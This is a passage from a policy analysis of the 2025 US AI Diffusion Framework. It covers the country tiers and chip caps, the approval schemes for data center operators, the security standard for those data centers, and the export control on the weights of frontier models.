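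Operators had little time to use the program in its original form. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) launched it, the agency said it was already developing more regulations and guidance, which gave potential applicants a reason to wait. In January 2025, little more than three months later, BIS reworked the program into two types of approval, the Universal and National Validated End User, as part of the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Its November 2026 rule then removed the data center program from the EAR, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

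## Country tiers and compute limits in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on how AI chips and models could spread around the world. It limited the computing power that most countries could import and let companies and governments raise those limits by accepting security conditions. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, called it possibly the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history. The Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

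### Three groups of countries

Before the framework, exporters needed a license for covered chips only if the chips were going to certain countries or to companies from restricted countries. BIS (2025) extended the requirement worldwide, with exceptions, for the more powerful class of chips, 3A090.a, and for computers containing them. BIS also widened its foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan needed permission to go to Poland even if it never passed through the United States.

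The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies in these places could buy any number of chips under a license exception if they and their ultimate parent companies were also headquartered in the group.

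For these sales, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models, without permission from BIS. The supplier had to send BIS this certification if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is therefore slightly too strong in stating that "no restrictions apply" to these sales.

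Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China, were in the most restricted tier. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these places and for companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.

Every other country fell into a large middle group, which included India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and some close US partners. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* lists Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union (EU) among the friendly countries that BIS left out of the top group. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies.

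How the rule treated a data center depended on both its location and where its owner was headquartered. A Swiss-owned data center in Germany could not use the exception for allies, although BIS would presume approval if its supplier applied for a license. If a French company wanted to build in Poland, BIS would presume approval because the company was French, but the chips would count toward Poland's limit. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would normally refuse applications, and the text does not make clear which policy would then apply to the French company.

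### Limits for the middle group

BIS set the limits in TPP, and the White House converted them into numbers of "advanced GPUs". Its figures work out to about 15,800 TPP per GPU, roughly the performance of one H100.

| How the chips arrive | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
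| Ordinary licenses, if the government has given assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Buyers could order a small allowance of chips without a license. The allowance applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the supplier had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

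For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and then follow a policy of denial. Only chips it licensed from the start of 2025 would count toward the cap. Every country in the middle group had the same basic cap, including India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Iceland, with about 400,000.

BIS did not divide a country's cap among buyers, so one large data center could use most of it. But a company could not easily reserve capacity for later, because BIS required a purchase order with each application and would generally limit the license to the quantity ordered. It also set up a public dashboard to show how much of its cap each country had used.

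The basic country cap of 50,000 did not limit a country's total computing power, because small orders and chips for approved data center operators did not count toward it. Ten buyers that each used the full small-order allowance for three years could import a total of 51,000 H100s. Two National Validated End Users at their 2027 limit could add another 640,000 in the same country.

The limit for each NVEU rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until it reached 120,000 in early 2026. It then rose by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 at the start of 2027. The limits applied to a company's installed chips, so it could replace any that failed or were sold. A company that won NVEU approval in late 2026 would still have had the allowance from earlier quarters.

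### Universal and national approval

An operator that needed more chips could seek approval as a Universal Validated End User (UVEU) or a National Validated End User (NVEU). Both approvals required the operator to meet a detailed security standard, but they had different rules on who could apply and where an approved operator could build.

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United States or one of the 18 allies | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries |
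| Data centers | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | One country per approval |
| Compute limit | Shares of the company's worldwide total | Fixed limit that rises over time |
| Customer list for BIS | Not required | Required in the application and twice-yearly reports |
| Extra conditions at approval | None beyond the published standard | Possible, depending on the country's risks |

A UVEU could expand into a new country without separate approval, but it had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could still require a license or add conditions for those transfers. An NVEU needed a separate approval for each country. It also had to explain how it would check that its chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how quickly they exchanged signals with trusted servers nearby.

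The owner of the chips normally applied for approval, and any other company that operated them needed the same type of approval. Read literally, this rule would have prevented Microsoft from using UVEU status for chips that it owned but G42 operated, because G42, as an Emirati company, could not become a UVEU. Microsoft would have had to run the chips itself or find an operator from the United States or an allied country.

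The rule also involved governments in approving NVEUs. An NVEU from the middle group might have all its managers, staff and hardware under a government that the United States trusted less than its listed allies. That government could weaken its export controls or seize the chips, whatever the operator had promised. An agreement between governments would give US officials commitments from that government as well as from the operator. According to the White House, the agreements would also align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

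BIS described this requirement inconsistently. In the section on applications, it said that the United States "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where the NVEU wanted to operate. In its guidelines for approved operators, it required an arrangement between governments for NVEUs from outside the listed allies, but said this would be with "their government", apparently meaning the company's own. A Saudi company that wanted to build in Kenya might have been unsure whether it needed an agreement from the Saudi government, the Kenyan government or both.

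If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the NVEU's status. It could also stop a UVEU from operating in that country, so a US cloud company could lose access because of a diplomatic dispute even if it had followed every condition.

### How the share limits worked

UVEUs had no fixed cap, but BIS let each one place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. Each company's total included chips owned by its parent companies and subsidiaries. A UVEU headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there.

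For a US company with computing power equal to one million H100s, the limits would work out as follows:

- at least 500,000 in the United States;
- at most 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- at most 70,000 in any single country outside that group.

Suppose the company put exactly 500,000 in the United States and 250,000 in the middle group. The remaining 250,000 could go to allied countries such as Germany and Japan. The company would have to spread the middle group's 250,000 across at least four countries, because three at the 70,000 limit could hold only 210,000.

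Foreign chips counted toward the total, so a company could not increase its overseas allowance simply by buying more chips abroad. For every chip in the middle group, it needed three in the United States or allied countries. CSIS thought Microsoft's planned UAE sites could hold roughly 100,000 H100s. To put that many in one middle-group country, a company needed almost 1.43 million worldwide.

Limits set as a share of a company's total computing power favored large companies. A German cloud company with 20,000 H100s could put only 1,400 in Poland as a Universal Validated End User (UVEU), fewer than an ordinary buyer could receive in one year through the small-order exception. National Validated End User (NVEU) status would have suited it much better, because the fixed limits did not depend on company size. UVEU status was mainly useful to companies that already had a great deal of computing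 power and wanted to spread a modest part of it across many countries.

### Keeping the largest training runs at home

Training a leading AI model can require a very large cluster of chips in one place, but companies can run copies of the finished model on smaller groups of chips around the world. The administration wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries while letting other countries use the models. According to the fact sheet, the limits on UVEUs would keep "frontier training at home".

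BIS limited both the amount of hardware and how approved operators could use it. Operators needed permission to train models outside the listed countries if those models were covered by the framework's new control on model weights. They also needed permission to rent out computing power for training such models to companies headquartered outside those countries. They could adapt an existing model if this used no more than 25 percent of the computing operations in its original training. They could also sell access to finished models and rent out chips to run them.

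An NVEU with 320,000 H100s in Saudi Arabia could therefore serve many customers but could not use the chips to train the most advanced models without permission. The rule on use would have served some of the same purposes as the hardware limits, but it is harder to enforce because officials can count chips more easily than they can tell what a customer is running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the framework by citing advances in AI that could help people with little expertise develop chemical or biological weapons, and help governments conduct cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected AI to bring large benefits in medicine and education if trustworthy operators ran the systems securely. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the two main requirements for approved operators were to keep frontier-training capacity in a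 handful of countries and to adopt significant security measures.

The limits gave companies and governments reasons to accept US security conditions. An operator relying on ordinary licenses had to share a cap of about 50,000 H100s with all other such buyers in its country, while an NVEU would eventually get 320,000 for itself. A government could double its country's basic cap by giving assurances. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the framework as an effort to set the export and security terms for the market that would produce the most powerful AI systems. The framework could work only while buyers had no comparable supplier outside US control.

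### Objections to the framework

Nvidia opposed the rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent US technology companies said the rule would impede American businesses without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Critics argued that the limits would weaken US companies against foreign competitors.

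The White House gave a partial answer in its fact sheet, saying that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to avoid both the license requirement and the country caps, and that faster processing of these orders would improve on the existing system. But the number of orders is a poor guide to sales, since a single order for 170,000 H100s contains as many chips as 100 orders for 1,700 each. The rule might hardly affect a university but force a large cloud company, which matters far more to a chipmaker, to redesign its expansion plans.

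It is harder to judge whether the framework would have pushed buyers toward Chinese suppliers, because BIS never enforced it and nobody can measure the lost sales. The risk would have been greatest in middle-group countries where buyers wanted more than the basic cap but could not get NVEU approval, perhaps because their government would not make an agreement with the United States. If those buyers had turned to Chinese chips, the United States would have lost the sales and the chance to set security conditions.

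The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion* summarizes an article by Fatih Oktay, who argued that the framework would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" based on their willingness to side with the United States against China. The White House gave different criteria for the top group, including strong technology protection and a technology industry aligned with US interests. It also argued that other countries could still obtain large numbers of chips under the country caps and through approved operators.

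That answer works better for some countries than for others. Fifty thousand H100s would cover much of Iceland's demand, so Iceland would probably have objected mainly to its tier. Larger countries had more reason to object to the cap itself. The division of the EU is also hard to defend on practical grounds. A German company could buy chips without a license for a data center in Germany but needed permission to move them to Poland, even though both countries are in the EU single market. Poland could have doubled its cap by giving assurances, but this would not have put it on the list of allies.

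Rapid technical change also made the limits hard to set. The basic country cap was fixed for three years. As companies built larger clusters elsewhere, a country at its cap would have had a shrinking share of the world's computing power. More efficient training methods, however, could have let a developer produce a more capable model with the same chips. A fixed TPP cap could therefore become too strict for ordinary commercial use and too loose for security.

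BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* defends the three-year schedule as a way to make access predictable while reducing the risks from the spread of the largest clusters. BIS declined to set limits beyond 2027 because security needs, the AI industry and geopolitics were changing. For approved companies, the NVEU limit grew eightfold over the schedule, and a UVEU's overseas allowance grew with its total. Companies outside the program got no similar increase. This may have been intentional, since BIS wanted operators to accept its security terms, but it made the framework especially dependent on BIS approving good applicants quickly.

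The strongest argument for the framework is that operators could know in advance how many chips they could get and what conditions they had to meet. Microsoft and G42 had negotiated their terms in private, but under the framework a company in Brazil or India could read the published standard and calculate its maximum allowance. The weakest part was placing almost every country in a group with the same starting limit. BIS could have kept the two types of approval while setting different limits for Iceland and India.

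### The decision not to enforce it

By the end of January 2025, BIS and the US customs filing system had codes ready that exporters would have used to identify shipments to UVEUs and NVEUs in their official declarations. On 13 May, however, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told enforcement officials to ignore its requirements in the meantime.

The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. O'Melveny notes that BIS also cited concerns about access to foreign markets and relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The announcement of the rescission coincided with President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where the heads of several US companies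 were seeking to expand their AI investments.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the administration still wanted to keep important AI technology from US adversaries. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, promised an "inclusive" strategy for sharing technology with trusted countries. The older restrictions on chip exports remained in force. On the day of the announcement, BIS also published guidance on smuggling, the use of US chips to train Chinese models, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Nextgov, BIS warned that using the Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. This suggests that the new administration took Chinese competition seriously but preferred to restrict Huawei's chips rather than cap sales of American ones.

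The administration had no replacement ready. According to Mondaq, the framework had tried to restrict cloud companies from renting computing power to Chinese AI developers, and its removal appeared to leave those rentals unrestricted again. BIS did not adopt a new rule on remote access until November 2026.

The framework's text stayed in the EAR for those 18 months even though BIS was not enforcing it. Morrison Foerster says this left companies unsure about the parts that merely wrote older BIS guidance into regulation. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and both types of data center approval. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, along with an exception that lets private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage before they go to permitted customers.

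## The security standard written for approved data centers

A company with UVEU or NVEU approval could import far more chips than ordinary licenses allowed. In return, it had to meet the many conditions that BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* (2025) set on its owners, equipment, staff, buildings and networks. In October 2024, BIS had mostly told data centers which subjects to cover in a security plan. Three months later, it set specific requirements, including a limit on how many minutes guards could take to answer an alarm.

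BIS never enforced the standard and removed the data center program in November 2026. The requirements for site security, cybersecurity and staff were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The standard is still the most complete set of security conditions that the US government has published for foreign data centers. Because most license conditions are secret, it is also the best guide to what US officials considered a safe site.

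### Owners, partners and customers

A hostile investor could gain access to a data center by choosing the people who run it, so BIS adopted a test that the US government applies to companies that handle classified information, called foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The test covers power that a foreign investor holds but has not used. Officials consider the size and source of foreign stakes, the company's record of obeying US law, and whether the investor's government has a history of spying on the United States. BIS added the operator's financial health to these factors, since a company short of money is easier to buy or bribe. It also added any links between the operator's managers or owners and the governments, companies or nationals of restricted countries.

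BIS counted foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) only from Macau and the D:5 countries, so a company owned by the Saudi state could pass. For those restricted countries, BIS wanted no FOCI factors. A defense contractor with a foreign owner can sometimes keep its clearance if the owner transfers its voting rights to independent US citizens, but BIS did not mention any such remedy for data centers.

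The operator also had to report stakes held by companies headquartered in restricted countries, or by anyone on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's main sanctions list. It had to report its debts to them too. BIS exempted holdings under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only for operators whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or one of the 18 allies, so private operators had to report stakes of any size.

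For any company worth more than $100 million, $1 million is the lower figure. In a cloud company worth $1 trillion, it buys 0.0001 percent of the shares, which gives the holder no influence. BIS required operators to add together the holdings of affiliated investors, and of bodies that restricted-country governments controlled, so that a government could not split a large stake among many small funds. But a listed company often can't identify shareholders who hold through brokers, and BIS did not say how much effort it had to make to find them. A reportable stake did not automatically disqualify the operator. A plain percentage threshold would probably have identified the investors who mattered with much less paperwork.

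Operators had to disclose joint ventures and other cooperation with companies from restricted countries. Operators, their parent companies and their subsidiaries also had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, which ban or require notice of certain investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. A Saudi operator that wanted to buy a stake in a Chinese chip designer would have faced the same limits as a US fund.

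These terms did not expressly cover other companies controlled by the same person. G42 reportedly transferred its Chinese holdings to Lunate, which G42's chairman also oversees. That transfer might have satisfied the investment condition, but officials could still have objected to it under the broader FOCI test.

BIS also barred ties to military and military-intelligence users, including joint research. The definition of "military user" it cited covers national armed forces, police and intelligence agencies without naming countries. Read literally, the ban would have disqualified US cloud companies that work for the Pentagon, which BIS can't have intended.

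The operator had to make sure that nobody used its controlled equipment to support the militaries or intelligence services of restricted countries, or human rights abuses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. It could turn away a Chinese army institute by name, but it would have had much more trouble judging whether the host country's police were using rented servers for an ordinary investigation or for repression. An operator owned by the host government could hardly refuse to serve it.

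### Chinese chips and network equipment

The January 2025 standard was narrower than the October 2024 regulation, which had covered all equipment of Chinese origin. An operator had to show that it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on three groups of products:

- AI chips at or above the 3A090.a thresholds, and computers containing them, from companies headquartered in restricted countries;
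- advanced networking equipment from those companies, including telecom and encryption equipment and the links that join computers into clusters;
- equipment and services on the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

The first two restrictions depended on where the maker was headquartered, not where the factory was. An operator could use an American company's switch assembled in China, but not a Huawei switch assembled in Malaysia. It could also keep a Chinese power supply, unless another US order covered it. This approach was much more practical than a ban on everything made in China, but someone could still tamper with American equipment in a Chinese factory.

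The FCC list names products and services that the US government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. It includes Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, certain Hikvision and Dahua surveillance cameras, and services from China Telecom and China Mobile. An operator therefore had to check its cameras and network carriers as well as its servers. The list also changes, so an operator could have passed in 2025 and had forbidden equipment in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, mentions recent FCC additions as one of several US moves against foreign-made data center equipment.

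BIS had a good security reason to exclude network equipment. Switches and routers carry traffic between servers, and anyone who secretly controls them may be able to copy data or break into other machines. The security case for excluding Chinese AI chips is less direct. A Huawei processor in a separate hall doesn't give Huawei access to Nvidia processors next door, although the technicians who service it might learn about the site. Excluding those chips would also have taken customers from Huawei, which may have been part of its appeal to US officials.

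The cost depended on what an operator already owned. A company planning its first data center could order from other suppliers and would lose mainly the chance to bargain with Chinese ones. G42 said it scrapped as much as $2 billion of Chinese hardware. BIS did not define "dependency", which left some room for argument. A site that routed all its traffic through Huawei equipment plainly had one, but it is less obvious that a site with a single Huawei switch in a storeroom did.

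### Who could work there unescorted

BIS required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and set specific tests for people who could enter the building without an escort.

| Person's background | Treatment under the standard |
|---|---|
| Named on a US Treasury sanctions list | Screen for listing |
| Past work for a restricted country's government, military or intelligence service | Exclude |
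| Past work for a party on the Entity List or a Treasury sanctions list | Exclude |
| Past work for any other company headquartered in a restricted country | Investigate continuing ties and obligations |
| Citizenship of a restricted country, with none of the above | No special treatment |

A German citizen who once worked for Huawei in Düsseldorf could be excluded, because Huawei is on the Entity List, while a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked for Microsoft would face no extra check. Microsoft's reported license conditions and G42's own staff rules had instead excluded people by country.

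BIS did not explain the choice in the standard, but employment and ties are a better guide to the risk it was worried about. A former employer may still have influence over someone through a pension, a confidentiality agreement or old colleagues. Citizenship alone is weak evidence of such influence, and a ban based on it would exclude many people who left China or Iran because they opposed the government. Employers also risk breaking US discrimination law if they apply export rules too broadly. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against immigrant workers while checking their status for export compliance.

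The employment test could still be very unfair. BIS set no time limit, so a summer job in a government office 25 years earlier counted as much as a recent career in military intelligence. The test did not distinguish a schoolteacher on the state payroll from an official in a security ministry. Russia and Iran conscript young men, and BIS did not say whether compulsory service was "employment". BIS provided no appeal and no way for an employer to seek an exception for someone obviously harmless.

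The burden would also have fallen mainly on people from the restricted countries, since they are the most likely to have worked for employers there. Katten lists Iraq and Lebanon among the D:5 countries, along with China and Russia. A data center in the Gulf that recruits engineers from across the region would have had to investigate or exclude many Iraqis and Lebanese because of careers that have nothing to do with China. A ten-year limit, with exceptions for low-risk government jobs, would have removed much of the unfairness without weakening security much.

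Employment checks have weaknesses too. They rely on records that an employer in Abu Dhabi may not be able to verify in Shenzhen, and a trained intelligence officer would have a false history ready. China's government can also put pressure on someone who has never worked there but whose parents live there. BIS partly addressed these weaknesses by requiring operators to run an insider threat program, based on a guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so that they would keep monitoring staff after hiring them.

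BIS applied the employment exclusions to people with unescorted access to the data center, which most naturally means the building. The exclusions did not clearly apply to an engineer with full control of the servers from another city, who could do much more damage than an unescorted electrician. The general vetting plan did have to cover that engineer.

### FedRAMP High and the NIST catalogue

For general security, BIS relied on two existing US standards. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls, from password rules to fire suppression. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for US government agencies, selects sets of controls from this catalogue according to how much harm a failure could cause. FedRAMP High includes about 410 controls and is for systems whose failure could cause severe or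 catastrophic harm, such as those that support emergency services.

An operator that meets FedRAMP High must, among other things, require more than a password at login, encrypt sensitive data, keep and review activity logs, scan regularly for known software flaws, and rehearse its response to an attack. BIS asked for security "consistent with" these requirements but did not require FedRAMP approval. That mattered for foreign companies, since a data center with no US government customers would have had trouble finding an agency to sponsor it.

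BIS also named nine controls from the NIST catalogue:

| NIST control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant system access according to each person's role |
| AT-2(1) | Train staff with practical exercises, such as simulated phishing |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the building's physical defenses |
| CM-7(4) | List forbidden software and block it |
| CM-11(2) | Let only specially authorized users install software |
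| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances around the clock |
| PM-3 | Budget for security |
| PS-7 | Apply staff security rules to contractors |

Some of these controls add real protection, especially the attempts to break into the building, which can expose a propped-open door that a paperwork review would miss. Others add little to FedRAMP High, which already includes PS-7 and has a stricter software rule than CM-7(4). FedRAMP High lets only approved programs run, while CM-7(4) blocks a list of prohibited programs, which an attacker can evade by writing a new one.

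FedRAMP High also fit the purpose imperfectly. Its designers wanted government services to stay available as well as secret, so it requires arrangements to resume work at another site after a disaster. Those arrangements make sense for an emergency call system but do nothing to keep a Chinese company from gaining access to a cluster of AI chips. BIS allowed certification in a manner "appropriate" to its conditions, which may have let assessors adapt such requirements, but it did not say which ones they could drop.

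An outside assessor had to attest every year that the data center complied, and the operator had to make the result available to BIS. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have certified a cloud provider at the High level before. These requirements would have prevented operators from using a friendly local firm with no security expertise. They would also have made foreign operators dependent on a small group of mostly American firms, whose staff would need to travel to the site and see its most sensitive records.

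BIS also required operators to follow all the best practices in the National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and related goals from CISA. The two agencies had written these documents as advice, and BIS made them mandatory without rewriting them. Advice can recommend that an organization "consider" a measure or adapt it to circumstances, but an operator that could lose its approval needs to know exactly what counts as compliance. Operators also had to log how people used their systems, including outside programs that connected to them, which would at least give investigators records to examine after a breach.

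### Buildings, tampering and seizure

BIS prohibited windows in the areas that held servers. It also applied three passages from the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms where staff handle highly classified intelligence. The building needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. An alarm system could replace the patrol but not the guards that PE-3(3) separately required at chosen entrances.

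A fifteen-minute response is fast enough to stop thieves from emptying a hall, because full server racks are heavy and hard to move, but too slow to stop someone who knows which storage drive to pull and can leave within five minutes. The inner doors, cameras and locked cabinets therefore did more than the outer fence to protect data, while the fence and guards did more to protect the chips.

Most commercial data centers already have few windows and many guards, so these conditions would have been cheap for a new site to meet. An operator in a converted office building, or one renting a floor in a building shared with other companies, might have had to move.

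The operator also had to install software and hardware that could "detect and defeat" tampering. BIS gave illicit modification as an example but named no technology. A seal on a server case might reveal tampering but not stop it. Much stronger methods exist, such as chips that will not start if someone has altered their firmware, but an operator could not tell whether BIS expected them.

Each site needed a security plan based on an analysis of who might attack it, where it was vulnerable, how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do. Operators could therefore plan differently for a data center near a hostile border than for one in Brazil, and this requirement is probably the most adaptable part of the standard.

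BIS also required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". A company can prepare for thieves or for creditors with court orders, but it can't stop the host country's army. At best, its staff could erase stored data, disconnect the network and alert US officials before soldiers reached the servers, though that might mean disobeying their own government. BIS therefore had to rely on agreements between governments, which it wanted for most NVEUs, to address this risk.

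### Shipping and disposal

To protect the chips in transit, the operator had to agree a shipment security plan with the supplier, use vetted carriers, and keep a continuous record of who held the goods. On arrival, it had to inspect the shipment and count the contents. These steps guard against smugglers, who may replace expensive servers with cheap ones, and intelligence services, which may open a crate, alter the hardware and send it on.

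BIS made the approved operator, as well as the exporter, responsible for the chips in transit. This gave the operator a reason to choose carriers carefully. But the operator had 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering, which is long enough for stolen servers to cross several borders. Since someone had to count the goods on arrival anyway, a limit of two or three days would have been reasonable.

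The operator also needed verifiable procedures for erasing data and disposing of equipment. Old AI chips stay useful for a long time. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, which is still above the 4,800 threshold. A data center that replaces thousands of them could easily supply a large cluster to someone else. BIS did not require operators to destroy old chips, and its reporting rules allowed for resale, but it barred transfers without permission to restricted-country companies and other prohibited parties. It also said that disposal must not help anyone exceed the framework's compute limits.

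### What the standard could stop, and its cost

The conditions would have worked best against ordinary failures. A smuggler would have had to evade shipping records, an arrival count and periodic inventories, and a thief would have had to get past guards. A Chinese state fund could not have openly bought control of an approved operator. A careless administrator would have had fewer chances to install unsafe software. Several conditions covered the same risk in different ways, so one failure would not necessarily have let an attacker through.

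FedRAMP High might not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. It would have improved on the ordinary commercial security that CSIS researchers saw in the UAE, and it includes about four times as many controls as the 100 or so that G42 said it had adopted. But a company that passes FedRAMP assessments can still suffer a serious breach. Microsoft had held FedRAMP approvals for years before the 2023 breach for which the US review board criticized it. The hackers used a stolen digital key to read officials' email, including Raimondo's, and the board recommended changes to both FedRAMP and Microsoft.

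An annual assessment can confirm that an operator encrypts its data and checks its logs, but it can't show that no attacker has found a software flaw the operator doesn't know about, or that an administrator with a clean employment history hasn't taken a bribe. The standard would have made such attacks harder and given investigators better records, but a certificate would not have proved that a site could keep out China's best hackers.

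The assessment fees would have been modest for large operators. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, collected estimates of the cost of FedRAMP approval that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. If the process cost $3 million and H100s cost $30,000 each, the fee would equal 1 percent of chip spending for an operator with 10,000 H100s and 20 percent for one with 500. These estimates mostly concern cloud services already built for US agencies, so a foreign operator that had to rebuild its site, replace its network and hire new staff would have paid more.

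Large US cloud companies also had a head start, because several already ran services approved at the High level and could reuse their procedures and assessors. A company in India or Brazil might have had equally good security under international standards but still needed to document it again in the American format. BIS could have reduced this duplication by recognizing comparable certificates and requiring extra evidence only where they fell short.

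A common standard would have given the G42 executive who complained to CSIS part of the uniformity he wanted. But BIS did not automatically apply the standard to a neighboring operator that bought chips under an ordinary license or the small-order exception. Customers who disliked the screening could have gone to that operator instead, at least until the country reached its cap.

NIST has since begun writing guidance specifically for AI data centers. Its draft Special Publication 800-239 was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Wiley describes the draft as preliminary and suggests it could influence US government purchasing and commercial practice. NIST guidance doesn't bind foreign operators by itself, but BIS could make it binding by writing it into a license, much as it did with the NIST catalogue in January 2025.

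## Rules for protecting model weights abroad

A copy of a leading US model's weights in a foreign data center can be worth far more than the machines that run it. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost about $490 million. A model with 1 terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which cost $390,000 at $30,000 each.

Someone who steals a model's weights also gets around the chip controls. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips for months, but a thief could run a stolen model on a few dozen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that having the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers train into their models, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon. It added that a theft is permanent because the thief can send copies anywhere at almost no cost. BIS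 therefore included a control on weights in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, alongside the limits on chips.

### Which models the control covered

The control, classified as 4E091, applied to the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS chose this measure because models trained with more computation tend to perform better, though it conceded that someone might find a better measure. It left out models below this threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

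BIS illustrated the count with a very simple model. For each piece of training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter (the numbers that make up the weights) to produce an answer, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × pieces of training data**

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. These figures give 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The table also shows Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and the result of the same formula for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

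| Model | Released | Training operations | Share of the 4E091 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 percent |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 percent |

BIS excluded published weights of any size, so the control would not have covered Llama and DeepSeek-V3 anyway. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold in January 2025, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could also use up to 2.5 × 10^25 further operations to adapt a published model without the control applying to the adapted model.

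BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one. If unpublished data generated by a single model accounted for more than 10 percent of the training, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations training a model on the output of a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have exceeded the threshold, even though neither model did so alone.

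The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. But because the exemption depended on operations rather than ability, an unusually efficient closed model could have escaped the control while outperforming every open one.

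### Who could hold a copy

The BIS text required a license to send controlled weights to any country. A license exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed allies, as long as they kept the weights outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The storage site had to meet the cybersecurity, building and staff requirements of the standard for approved data centers, including security consistent with FedRAMP High. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications from companies headquartered anywhere else.

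An approved operator could store controlled weights in a listed country, or in another permitted country if a company from a listed country owned or operated the site. A Saudi company with National Validated End User (NVEU) status could therefore have had 320,000 H100s in its own buildings but not been allowed to store a leading closed US model there. It could have run open models and smaller closed ones, or let an American company operate the site. BIS did not restrict ordinary access, so a hospital in Riyadh could still have used the leading model over the internet.

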